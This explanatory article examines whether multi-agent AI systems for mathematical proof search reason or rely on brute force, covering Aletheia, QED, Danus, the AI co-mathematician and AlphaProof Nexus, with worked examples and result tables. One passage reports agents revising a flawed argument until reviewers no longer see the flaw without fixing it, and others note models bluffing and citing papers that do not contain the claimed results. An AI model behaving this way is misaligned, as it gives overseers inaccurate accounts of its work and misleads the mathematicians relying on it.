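# How to judge whether AI systems that search for mathematical proofs with many agents are reasoning or using brute force

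## What is being judged: proof, search and reasoning

Automated proof search uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Since 2025 the strongest systems have run many copies of a language model at once, sometimes thousands, which draft, criticise and repair proofs until one passes a check. Such systems have proved statements that mathematicians had left open, but people disagree about whether the systems reasoned their way to the proofs or made so many attempts that one was bound to work. The answer affects what to expect next, because a system that reasons should cope with other hard problems, while one that depends on volume should stall when a problem needs more attempts than its owner can pay for.

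### Proofs, models and agents

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps that ends at the statement in question, with each step following from axioms, known theorems or earlier steps. For example, 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can't cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. The complete proof is that the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, but every domino covers one of each. Longer proofs rest on lemmas, smaller statements that the author proves first and then uses. Published proofs leave out many details. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, compares research articles to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a fully explicit proof exists. A proof in ordinary mathematical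 language is called a prose proof, and a person or another model has to judge it.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. A proof that passes such a checker is a formal proof. The check shows whether the proof is correct but not how it was found, so a proof that came from a million blind guesses passes as easily as one that came from a single good idea. A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate proof, and it may be a proof checker, a language model or a human referee. Verifiers differ in reliability, and generating many attempts is useful only if the verifier is good enough to pick out the correct one. Two recent systems, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims based on a language model's review, and *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this kind of review from formal checking.

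A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a unit somewhat shorter than a word. It learns from very large amounts of text, and developers then train it further by rewarding good answers. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and usually picks one partly at random. Two runs on the same problem can therefore go quite differently, which is why running many copies helps.

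An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools and act on the results of its earlier steps. It might draft a lemma, write a short program to test it on small cases, find a counterexample and weaken the lemma.

A sub-agent is an agent that does one part of a task for the agent or program that started it. *QED* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, in which a coordinator agent assigns work to specialised agents that run in parallel.

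The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that starts agents, passes text between them and decides when to stop. Some of the search strategy can come from the scaffold or its instructions rather than from the model. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper about an optimisation algorithm, includes a prompt for a run with up to 64 agents at a time. Under its rules, most agents do not learn which approach is currently the favourite. The coordinator must group agents by mathematical idea, move some of them to neglected formulations when too many converge, and continue several incompatible approaches through multiple rounds. Agents working this way are doing something very different from making independent random guesses, though part of the credit for that belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

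### Why blind enumeration fails

If a proof has 100 steps and 1,000 moves are available at each, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, candidates. Ten thousand machines, each testing a billion candidates a second, would test about 3 × 10^29 of them in a billion years. A theorem has many proofs, but even if 10^100 of the candidates were correct, a blind guess would have only a one in 10^200 chance of finding one.

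In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) estimate the search time at roughly b^D, where b is the number of choices per step and D is the depth at which the proof lies. In the example, b^D is 10^300. They describe several ways to reduce it. Working forwards from known results and backwards from the goal until the two meet takes about 2b^(D/2), or 2 × 10^150. A searcher who can first guess every tenth intermediate statement and then fill the gaps needs a constant multiple of b^(D/10), which is 10^30. Discarding unpromising branches lowers b itself. Barkeshli and colleagues combine these reductions into an "effective branching factor", in effect the number of choices per step that the search still has to explore, and suggest that in a good system it is not much above 1.

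How much a search gains from more agents depends on the number of effective choices per step. With 1,000 effective choices, ten thousand times more computing lets the search go one and a third steps deeper. With 1.1, a 100-step proof takes only about 14,000 candidates, and the same increase in computing adds another 97 steps. This is a crude model, but it suggests that more computing helps mainly when the system already chooses steps well.

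When a proof is long, the "brute force" hypothesis worth testing is that the model generates plausible-looking steps with little ability to predict which will work, and the verifier identifies the rare success. The stronger claim, that the system enumerates steps blindly, isn't a sensible reading of "brute force" for a proof of that length.

### Brute force, guided search and reasoning

Brute-force search relies on trying many candidates, with little or no guidance about which are promising. Guided search also tries many candidates, but selects each one based on a judgement of what is likely to work. Reasoning, in the sense that evidence can test, means choosing steps because of the content of the problem and what earlier attempts revealed, and drawing only conclusions that follow, so that a correct proof turns up after few candidates. Whether it involves any understanding or experience is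 a separate question. On the chessboard, a brute-force solver tries every arrangement of dominoes. A guided solver abandons an arrangement as soon as it leaves a single square that no domino can cover. A solver who reasons uses the colours of the squares to show that no arrangement works.

Search and reasoning overlap, and people search too. To prove that P implies Q, Gowers explains, a mathematician often looks for an intermediate statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates for R, so the mathematician has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. Successful research therefore requires an efficient search, which relies heavily on judgements of what is probably true. In an earlier talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), Gowers set out to analyse how people shrink the search space, with the aim of teaching computers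 to do the same. Henri Poincaré made a similar point in 1908: "To invent, I have said, is to choose" (reprinted in Brain Pickings, *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor’s Mind Works, 1908*, 2012). He added that the sterile combinations never even come to the inventor's mind. Whether an AI system was reasoning therefore depends on how well it chose what to try, and evidence that it searched does little to settle the question.

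In chess, one can measure that by comparing how much search goes into a single move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, put the figure at hundreds of moves for a human grandmaster, tens of thousands for their program AlphaZero, and tens of millions for conventional engines. AlphaZero used learned judgement in place of most of that search. It looked at about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and beat it 155 games to 6 in a match of 1,000, with the rest drawn.

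In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) list several marks of brute force: the program generates candidates and tests them, the mathematical content of the problem does not inform the order in which it does this, and the number of steps is far too large for a person to survey. The theorem prover EQP fits this description well. In 1996 it settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra, with a 13-line derivation that it found after eight days and more than 2.6 million attempts at rewriting formulas.

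Dean and Naibo apply the same label to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a record-size "cap set", a collection of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch needed about 2.5 million rounds, and in each round a language model proposed a short program for ranking points. Comparing that figure with the more than 10^1975 possible collections overstates the model's contribution, because a fixed procedure turned every ranking into a valid cap set and so excluded most of those collections whatever the model proposed. A better test is to replace the model with something else. Dean and Naibo report that FunSearch's developers could not find some of the same constructions when they used random mutations or a different language model instead. Dean and Naibo call those trials unsystematic, and they doubt that a model with no training on cap sets understood anything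 about them. Even so, the trials suggest that the model's proposals were better than random ones, and guided search with a low success rate seems the fairer description.

### What each explanation predicts

A system that relies on volume should differ from one that reasons in five ways. Guided search falls between the two columns, and its position depends on how good the guidance is.

| Evidence | If volume did the work | If reasoning did the work |
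|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Tiny: nearly all independent runs fail | A fair share of independent runs succeed |
| Number of candidates examined | Huge, and rising steeply with the length of the proof | Small next to the number available |
| Results without a swarm | One agent almost never succeeds | One agent with enough time solves many of the same problems |
| Ideas in the finished proofs | Long calculations, case checks and detours | A central idea that explains why the statement holds |
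| Performance on unfamiliar problems | Falls off sharply | Holds up reasonably well |

A low success rate is weaker evidence of brute force than it looks, because good mathematicians also fail at most of what they try on a famous problem. A high rate can also mislead, because an agent may spend hours trying and dropping hundreds of approaches within one "attempt". The rate therefore means little without a count of the approaches tried. The cleanest test is probably to run a single agent instead of many, since this removes most of the search and leaves the model unchanged.

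Finished proofs are the hardest evidence to interpret. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), the reporter Joseph Howlett describes the first round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians posed ten lemmas from their own unpublished work. He says the AI proofs often reached the conclusion by a roundabout route, with "a lot of brute force" and existing tools rather than new concepts. He also mentions a proof that several mathematicians called beautiful and would never have thought of. Brute force in this sense describes the written proof, which uses a long calculation where a person would want an idea. An agent may have written such a proof on its first try.

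Unfamiliar problems help rule out recall, another possible explanation for a correct proof. A model that saw a proof in training can reproduce it in a single attempt and appear insightful. First Proof therefore used lemmas from papers that were not yet online, and published its own solutions only in encrypted form until the week of the test was over.

### From exhaustive cases to open problems

Computer proofs are usually compared to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,834 configurations, which a computer checked one by one in over a thousand hours. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the result lacked a sense of structure. Dean and Naibo point out that the computer's part was to confirm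 a lemma within a strategy that people had devised. This proof is a poor model for a swarm of agents because all 1,834 cases belong to it, and it fails if one is missing, whereas a swarm's failed drafts do not appear in the final text. Anyone who calls an AI result brute force should say whether they mean that the proof contains many cases or that it took many attempts to find.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's olympiad for school students, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps in Lean, and each proof that passes the checker is used to train its language model further. It had trained on millions of problems, and during the contest it continued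 training on variations of the contest problems that it generated. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The solutions took between minutes and three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. This approach used a large amount of training and search, guided by what the model had learned. It also produced at least one non-obvious construction, which Gowers, who helped score the solutions, found very impressive.

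A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, this time for proofs written in prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that OpenAI's model solved five of six problems for 35 points, within the students' time limits and without internet access or code. Three former medallists graded the proofs. The system had no formal checker to filter large numbers of guesses, which counts against the simplest brute-force explanation. But in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team said that the system used several agents and a lot of parallel computing. OpenAI did not disclose the cost per problem. The team also used a lot of computing on problem six and got "no answer", so heavy computing was not enough to solve it.

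In the same interview, Alex Wei of OpenAI called the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, "still very far away". But one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, and ten thousand agents have worked on another, the Navier–Stokes problem. Dean and Naibo had argued in 2024 that AI successes were brute force and would stay confined to logically simple statements, the kind that a single finite example can establish. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about every one of infinitely many numbers, and they placed it beyond that limit. Its proof contradicts their forecast but doesn't rule out brute force, because a theorem's logical form can't show how a system found the proof. A proof is itself a finite object that a computer can check, as Dean and Naibo acknowledge, so a long enough enumeration would reach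 a proof of any provable statement.

AI systems have solved less famous open problems in larger numbers. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, ran parallel prover agents and a verifier agent on about 3,800 open problems from research papers, without human guidance on individual problems. The agents solved about 200, or about one in twenty of all the problems tried. Because several provers worked on each problem, the success rate per attempt could be quite different.

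## How agents write and criticise proofs in ordinary language

AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system that writes its proofs in Lean, can use the proof checker to determine when a proof is finished. A system that writes prose proofs has no such check, so another agent has to read and judge each draft. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which appeared in February 2026, is a fairly simple system of this kind.

### The generate, verify and revise loop

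*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system with three sub-agents, each of which makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model. The Generator writes a candidate solution to the problem. The Verifier either approves the solution or finds fault with it. The Reviser corrects faulty drafts and returns them to the Verifier. The loop stops when the Verifier approves a solution. If the number of attempts reaches a preset limit first, Aletheia returns no solution.

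For example, such a loop might be used to prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19. In the first draft, an agent assumes that there are only finitely many, multiplies them together to get P, and considers 4P + 1. None of these primes divides 4P + 1, since each leaves a remainder of 1. The agent concludes that 4P + 1 must have a new prime factor of the form 4k + 3.

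The critic tests this on a small case. If 3 and 7 were the only such primes, P would be 21 and 4P + 1 would be 85, which is 5 × 17. Both factors are new, but each is one more than a multiple of 4, so neither has the right form.

The reviser replaces 4P + 1 with 4P − 1, which does have the form 4k + 3. This number is odd, so each of its prime factors has the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3. Numbers of the form 4k + 1 multiply to give another number of that form, so at least one of the prime factors must have the form 4k + 3. That factor can't be on the list, because a prime that divides both P and 4P − 1 also divides 1. So no finite list is complete, and the proof goes through. (With P = 21, the new prime is 83.)

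The objection was useful because it identified exactly which step failed and left the rest of the plan intact. A system that discarded the draft and started over would have lost that information and might well have tried 4P + 1 again.

Aletheia's Verifier uses the same base model as its Generator, but it may still catch mistakes that the Generator missed. Feng and colleagues found that a model notices more of its own mistakes when it reads the final solution without the working that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Rethlas, a system from the team that later built Danus, applies the same idea. The Stanford mathematician Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Rethlas's author agent keeps its context from round to round and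 so remembers its dead ends, while a fresh referee with no memory reads each submission.

Research proofs also depend on published results, and a model that cites from memory often invents papers. Feng and colleagues report that internet access alone did not fix this. After they trained the model extensively to use search and browsing, obviously fictitious titles and authors became much rarer, but subtler errors remained. In one answer about divisors, the model attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain it. To catch such errors, someone has to compare the quoted theorem with the source. Letting the model run Python code, by contrast, reduced calculation errors only slightly.

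### What Aletheia solved, and out of how many

| Test | Answers returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style problems | 29 of 30 | 96% score on those answered, 93% overall |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% of those answered |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 13 of the 200 that mathematicians could grade |
| First Proof, first round | 6 of 10 | 6, taking the better of two runs |

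The Erdős problems are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the 700 tried were listed as open in a public database in December 2025. Mathematicians found 137 of the 200 gradable answers fundamentally flawed, although the Verifier had accepted them. Another 50 were correct only under an interpretation that Erdős did not intend, and that often made the problem trivial. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, five identified a solution already in the literature and four rediscovered one. The 700 problems therefore produced four new results, two of which solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself.

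This model was weak by later standards, and the First Proof results, which came from newer models, are much better. Aletheia's two runs used different base models but answered the same six problems and left the same four blank. One run got four right and the other five. Experts disagreed about one of the six solutions, which five of seven accepted. Leaving the same problems blank suggests that Aletheia has some ability to recognise when it has failed, which matters to anyone who has to read the output.

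Tests of Aletheia suggest that the loop of writing and criticising proofs does better than simply running the model more. Its developers compared it with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model and explores many ideas in parallel. On the olympiad-style problems, Deep Think's score rose with more computing and then levelled off. Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think did at any amount of computing they tried. Deep Think also solved only eight of the 13 Erdős problems, using about twice as much computing per problem, though this comparison is unfair to Deep Think because it covers only problems that Aletheia had already solved.

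The most impressive result was a calculation of "eigenweights", constants in arithmetic geometry that the mathematicians who defined them could not determine in general. People posed the questions, and Aletheia produced all the mathematics, using methods from a field unfamiliar to those mathematicians. Deep Think failed on all three prompts involved, although the two systems used similar amounts of computing in total across the research prompts compared.

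### Why longer proofs need a memory

A single loop becomes inefficient as the proof grows. Rethlas keeps everything in one document, and Liu points out that the author agent has to reread all of it every round, including proofs of lemmas it only needs to quote. Rethlas also follows one approach at a time, and adding author agents doesn't help because two agents can't safely edit the same document at once.

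A system can need far fewer attempts if it keeps the parts of a proof that work. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and the system has an even chance of getting each one right. If it rewrites the whole proof every time, it needs roughly a million attempts on average, because all 20 lemmas must be right in the same attempt. If it keeps each lemma once a verifier has accepted it, it needs about 40 attempts at single lemmas. This assumes that the 20 lemmas are the right ones and that the verifier makes no mistakes, and both assumptions can fail in practice. Still, a count of attempts is hard to interpret without knowing what each attempt reused from earlier ones.

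### Keeping the plan: QED

QED is an open-source system whose developers noticed that models abandon their plans too easily. A model tends to switch strategies when it reaches a difficult step, and over many rounds it moves from one plan to another without completing any.

QED therefore separates planning from writing. A decomposer agent breaks the theorem into precisely stated intermediate claims, records which depend on which, and marks the most difficult. A single prover then follows this plan to write the complete proof. One verifier checks that the draft proves exactly the intended statement, that its citations match their sources word for word, and that its parts fit together. If the draft passes, another verifier checks it step by step.

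When a draft fails, a regulator agent decides how much to keep:

- If the plan is sound, the prover gets its draft back with the verifiers' objections.
- If the plan has a gap, the decomposer amends it and the prover writes a new proof.
- If the approach is hopeless, the decomposer makes a new plan, and it can see the earlier plans and the reasons why they failed.

The mistake with 4P + 1 would probably go back to the prover, because the strategy of building a new number from the known primes still works. Each kind of retry has a limit, so a run eventually stops.

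Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects for which they knew of no published solution. QED solved five of them, two in probability and one each in algebraic geometry, fluid dynamics and inverse problems. The experts judged all five results to be original, and thought three of them comparable to work in established specialist journals. The algebraic geometry expert already had an unpublished proof, but QED found a different one. In inverse problems, QED's first solution showed that the experts had made their conditions too weak, and QED then solved a corrected version. Many of the 13 failures were well-known open problems.

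The successful runs needed few drafts. *QED* lists between one and six for each statement in the solved projects, and never more than two separate plans. These counts leave out the failed projects, and they don't show how many ideas the prover considered while writing a draft. Even so, they are far from what we'd expect of a system that generates proofs in bulk and waits for one to pass. Across all 18 projects, QED's verifier accepted 17 of the 214 drafts that it checked in its main configuration, and the experts agreed with it every time. The five solved projects cost about $50 to $1,000 each.

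The developers also tested the two probability problems without the plan. GPT-5.5 Pro attempted each problem five times, and all ten answers left out essential steps. QED itself completed neither proof in a simpler mode, in which the prover received its last draft and the criticism of it but had no fixed plan. It kept changing strategy and never wrote more than 10 pages, whereas the successful proofs ran to 20 and 15 pages. In another test, the developers removed the rule that the prover must mark the hardest step and write it out in full. The prover then proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. Two problems are a small sample, but they suggest that giving the prover criticism is not always enough.

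QED counts any change to the theorem as a failure. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for machine-learning theory that allows such changes but keeps track of them. If an obstacle lies in the theorem itself, the system opens a separate branch for a related statement and records how it differs from the original. Nine runs on parts of open problems all produced theorems, but only two of these matched the original question, according to the system's own reviewers. The other seven runs ended with special cases, restricted methods or extra assumptions, so the number of theorems alone would be misleading.

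### Sharing accepted facts: Danus

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents can work on the same proof because none of them has to hold all of it. A main agent plans the work and assigns it to between three and nine workers. Each worker takes a small task, such as a lemma, a counterexample or a simplified case, and submits its claim with a proof and a list of the accepted facts that the proof uses. A fresh copy of the verifier reads the submission, and if it accepts the proof, the claim becomes a fact that any worker can use without proving it again. The facts and their dependencies form a graph, which grows until it contains the theorem or its refutation. The main agent cannot add facts, so its unproved guesses are not used as premises.

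Failed attempts, plans and counterexamples go into a separate shared memory, which workers can learn from but can't cite as proof. In the primes example, 85 would go into the memory as a counterexample, while "every number of the form 4k + 3 has a prime factor of that form" would become a fact. Every hour or two the main agent reads the logs, summarises where the search is stuck, gets strategic advice from a stronger model and gives the workers new directions.

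If a fact turns out to be false, Danus deletes it along with every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This happened in one of the six case studies, a theorem about singularities, where Danus had relied on an incorrect definition in a published source. After mathematicians spotted the mistake, Danus removed 23 facts, found a correct source and rebuilt the argument from the remaining facts.

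Liu and colleagues give full counts for four of the case studies:

| Problem | Workers | Facts accepted | Facts the theorem needs | Human help with the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | 5 | 100 | 37 | None |
| Index theorem for foliations | 7 | 784 | 77 | A method for two of five cases, and hints for a stronger version |
| Weighted homogeneous singularities | 7 | 687 | About 10 | Finding the erroneous definition |
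| Tangent classes of matroids | 7 | 3,157 | 664 | Noticing that the first solution covered only a weaker version |

Workers chose facts that seemed relevant to the theorem, so their work is better described as guided search than as brute force, though most of the accepted facts went unused and the guidance was sometimes poor. Danus needed hardly any search to prove the conjecture about the growth of the Matryoshka numbers, a sequence that appears in the mathematics of cosmological models. The proof took ninety minutes, with one recorded attempt and no dead ends.

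The matroid problem offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Rethlas, using the same worker and verifier models as Danus, failed in three attempts to produce a proof that its verifier accepted. Danus succeeded after about five days. Liu and colleagues plausibly credit how Danus organises the work. But Danus also ran seven workers and consulted a stronger model 13 times, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of shared facts from that of extra computing.

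A long chain of facts also requires a very reliable verifier. The matroid theorem depends on 664 facts by the original count, or 499 by Liu's later one. If each accepted fact had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a proof that used 664 of them would have an almost 50% chance of containing at least one error. Deleting facts helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

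More workers did not always get Danus past an obstacle. In the foliation problem, it divided the theorem into five cases without help and solved three by a method the experts had not expected. It then got stuck on the two cases the experts considered easier, until one of the experts suggested a standard technique. Liu and colleagues conclude that additional workers help when a route to the solution exists and someone has to find it. They also conclude that when the proof needs an idea that no single call to the model would suggest, the workers repeat themselves and accumulate shallow facts.

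Danus has a successor, Pharos, which the team built for stronger models. Its workers spend one or two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. Liu reports that Pharos took just under 20 hours, without human intervention, to find a new algebraic proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved by other means. Pharos accepted 273 facts during the search, and the final proof used four of them.

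### Directing sub-agents: the AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind designed its AI co-mathematician to work with a person who can redirect it at any time. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project coordinator that agrees on goals with the user and divides the work into parallel "workstreams". Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can start sub-agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof.

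The sub-agents write their work to a shared file system, so one workstream can use a program or result from another. Reports on failed approaches stay there too, so the user and the coordinator can consult them when planning the next attempt. Unlike the verifier in Danus, the reviewers remain the same from one round to the next, and a workstream is complete only when all of them approve its report. If the workstream's coordinator can't satisfy them, it escalates the dispute, and the user sees a warning that the report is unfinished.

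The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to study whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation, an open question in group theory. A presentation describes a group by generators and relations, and it is just finite if dropping any one relation makes the group infinite. The coordinator started one workstream to prove that every finite group has one and another to disprove it. A coding sub-agent found two presentations without the property, and its workstream developed them into a general method. This did not settle the question, because a group has many presentations and only one needs the property. While discussing the report, a reviewer agent noticed a way to prove that every finite group does have such a presentation, and the workstream switched to writing up that proof. Lackenby filled a gap in the draft.

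The system also does well without a user. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI, it solved 23 of 48, or 48%, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. These problems require a final answer, not a proof. The co-mathematician had no limit on how many times it could call the model, whereas Epoch AI's usual tests cap the number of tokens, so some of the improvement could come from extra computing.

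Carrying a draft from one round to the next can also make matters worse. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent with a flawed argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewers can no longer see the flaw, without fixing it. In other cases the reviewers never agree, and the draft's reasoning becomes more detached from the mathematics over many rounds of revision. Early users have learned to recognise such workstreams and to trust their output less.

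## How agents search with a proof checker in the loop

A language model that reviews proofs can accept a wrong one, as Aletheia's Verifier did for most of the Erdős problems it answered. An agent that writes its proof in Lean gets a more reliable check after every edit, and the error messages show where a step failed. But the agent has to write out every detail in a form that Lean accepts, which is often harder than finding the argument.

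### Filling the gaps in a proof sketch

A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof, and each tactic either closes a goal or changes it into others. The placeholder `sorry` closes a goal without proving it, but Lean still checks the rest of the proof. An agent can therefore write an outline, called a proof sketch, with `sorry` at the hard steps and find out whether the theorem would follow if those steps were proved.

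Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, include a complete record of their agent working on a small algebra problem. It concerns systems in which the order of multiplication can matter. If xy = −yx, then (x + y)² = x² + y², because the square expands to x² + xy + yx + y² and the middle terms cancel. With the main step missing and the names changed, a sketch of the proof looks like this:

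```lean
theorem square_of_sum {R : Type*} [Ring R] (x y : R)
    (hswap : x * y = -(y * x)) : (x + y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have hcancel : x * y + y * x = 0 := by rw [hswap, neg_add_cancel]
  sorry
```

The line that begins with `have` proves a lemma, that the middle terms add up to zero. For the remaining step, the agent first tried `ring_nf`, a tactic that simplifies algebraic expressions, and then tried to substitute the lemma into the result. Lean reported that the substitution had failed because xy + yx did not appear anywhere in the goal. The agent's notes on this failure gave the reason: `ring_nf` is meant for systems where xy and yx are equal, so the agent would have to expand the square by hand. On its second attempt it replaced the faulty lines with these, which fill the gap:

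```lean
  rw [sq (x + y), sq x, sq y]
  rw [add_mul, mul_add, mul_add]
  rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (x * y), hcancel, zero_add]
```

The first line writes the squares as products, the second multiplies them out, and the third groups the middle terms and replaces them with zero. Lean accepted the proof.

The agent had the right mathematical idea from the start, and its first attempt failed only because it used the wrong Lean command. Many attempts in a formal search fail this way, so a large number of rejected drafts doesn't necessarily mean the agent was guessing at the mathematics.

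### From tree search to whole proofs

Earlier systems often built a proof one line at a time. In a tree search, a model looks at the current goal and suggests several tactics, Lean applies each one, and the program decides which of the resulting positions to explore. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that HyperTree Proof Search (2022) combined learned suggestions with a structured search in this way. AlphaProof also used tree search at the 2024 olympiad.

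Other systems wrote the whole proof before compiling it, and at first they relied heavily on making many attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) generated 1,024 attempted proofs per problem and solved 47 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. By January 2026 the leading systems were agents that wrote whole proofs and then repaired them using Lean's error messages. One of these, Aleph Prover, had solved 668 PutnamBench problems. Much of that improvement came from better models, so the change of method doesn't explain all of it.

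An agent that can edit the whole file can introduce a lemma, weaken it or abandon the plan, while a tree search builds a proof one tactic at a time. Tree search can still work well on short gaps in a proof, so some newer systems use a language model to write the outline and a tree search to fill in the small steps.

### What feedback, memory and tools contribute

Requena and colleagues built their agent, AxProverBase, one component at a time to see what each added. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen Putnam problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the main comparison.

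The closest thing to brute force in the study was its first setup, in which a model wrote complete proofs with no feedback. All the models tested this way solved only about 5% of the problems with 20 independent attempts at each, and further attempts helped very little.

The largest improvement came from refinement, in which the model revises its last draft using Lean's error messages. Memory helped second most. One version of the agent showed the model its last five attempts, while another had it keep short notes on what it had learned. The version with notes proved 7% more theorems on average at a 20% lower total cost. Tools for searching the web and Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved mathematics, helped least. With notes and search tools, the agent referred to nonexistent names about half as often as with feedback alone, and it spent more of its attempts on steps it still had to prove.

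The finished agent, with a larger thinking budget, solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run of up to 50 drafts per problem. Hilbert, a more elaborate system that breaks theorems into subgoals, solved 55.9% but used up to 1.9 billion tokens on a problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase. Learning from errors was evidently far more efficient here than writing more proofs from scratch. But these competition problems have known solutions, and the web search might have found some of them.

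### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, released in May 2026, applies the same loop to open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions, labeled A to D. Each starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may change. For a yes-or-no question, those parts can include the answer, so the agent can either prove or disprove the conjecture.

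Agent A runs several sub-agents that share no information. Each sub-agent works in episodes. During an episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the proof file, Lean compiles it after every edit, and any errors go into the model's next turn. If gaps remain in the proof at the end of an episode, the sub-agent adds a comment to the file about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from the updated file. When one sub-agent completes a proof, the others are stopped.

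Agent B can also send gaps in the sketch to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof finds a proof, the program inserts it into the sketch. If AlphaProof disproves the lemma, the sub-agent has to change its plan. Otherwise the sub-agent receives only a report that AlphaProof failed.

Agent C does not use AlphaProof, but its sub-agents share a population of sketches. A sub-agent takes a sketch from the population, works on it and puts the new version back. The difficulty is deciding which unfinished sketches are worth more work, since Lean can only determine whether a proof is complete. Agent C leaves this to a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which ranks seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are. Its instructions are to mark down sketches that rely on brute-force computation or that leave the central idea as a gap. The program converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the system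 used for chess players, and keeps the 64 highest-rated sketches as candidates. It then picks the one with the highest score on this formula:

score = q + 0.2 × √N / (v + 1)

Here q is the sketch's Elo rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the program has picked that sketch, and N is the total number of picks across all candidates. Suppose N is 100. A sketch with q = 0.9 that the program has picked nine times scores 1.1, while a new one with q = 0.6 scores 2.6, so the program picks the new one next. If the new sketch is still rated 0.6 after nine picks, its score falls to about 0.8 and the program returns to the stronger one. The formula therefore lets the program try new sketches without spending too long on weak ones.

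Agent D, the full system, combines the shared population with AlphaProof. It stores every subgoal AlphaProof has settled so that no sub-agent has to prove it again. Each prompt contains one sketch to improve, feedback from two others, and sometimes a random instruction, such as combining earlier ideas or trying something completely new.

Tsoukalas and colleagues use Erdős problem 125 as an example. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive "lower density", which means that their share of the numbers up to N eventually stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. The sub-agent decided that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the one containing the main difficulty. The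 sub-agent judged this step too large and split it up. One of the new lemmas finds a power of 3 close to a power of 4, and another shows that the sums leave gaps at that scale. AlphaProof then proved all six remaining goals. This is guided search, because the failure determined what the agent tried next.

### Results on open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean. They stopped each search after 3,000 episodes if it had not found a proof. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each, and experts confirmed that the nine Lean statements matched the intended questions. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated AI's success rate on Erdős problems at 1% to 2%,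 with most successes on easier ones.

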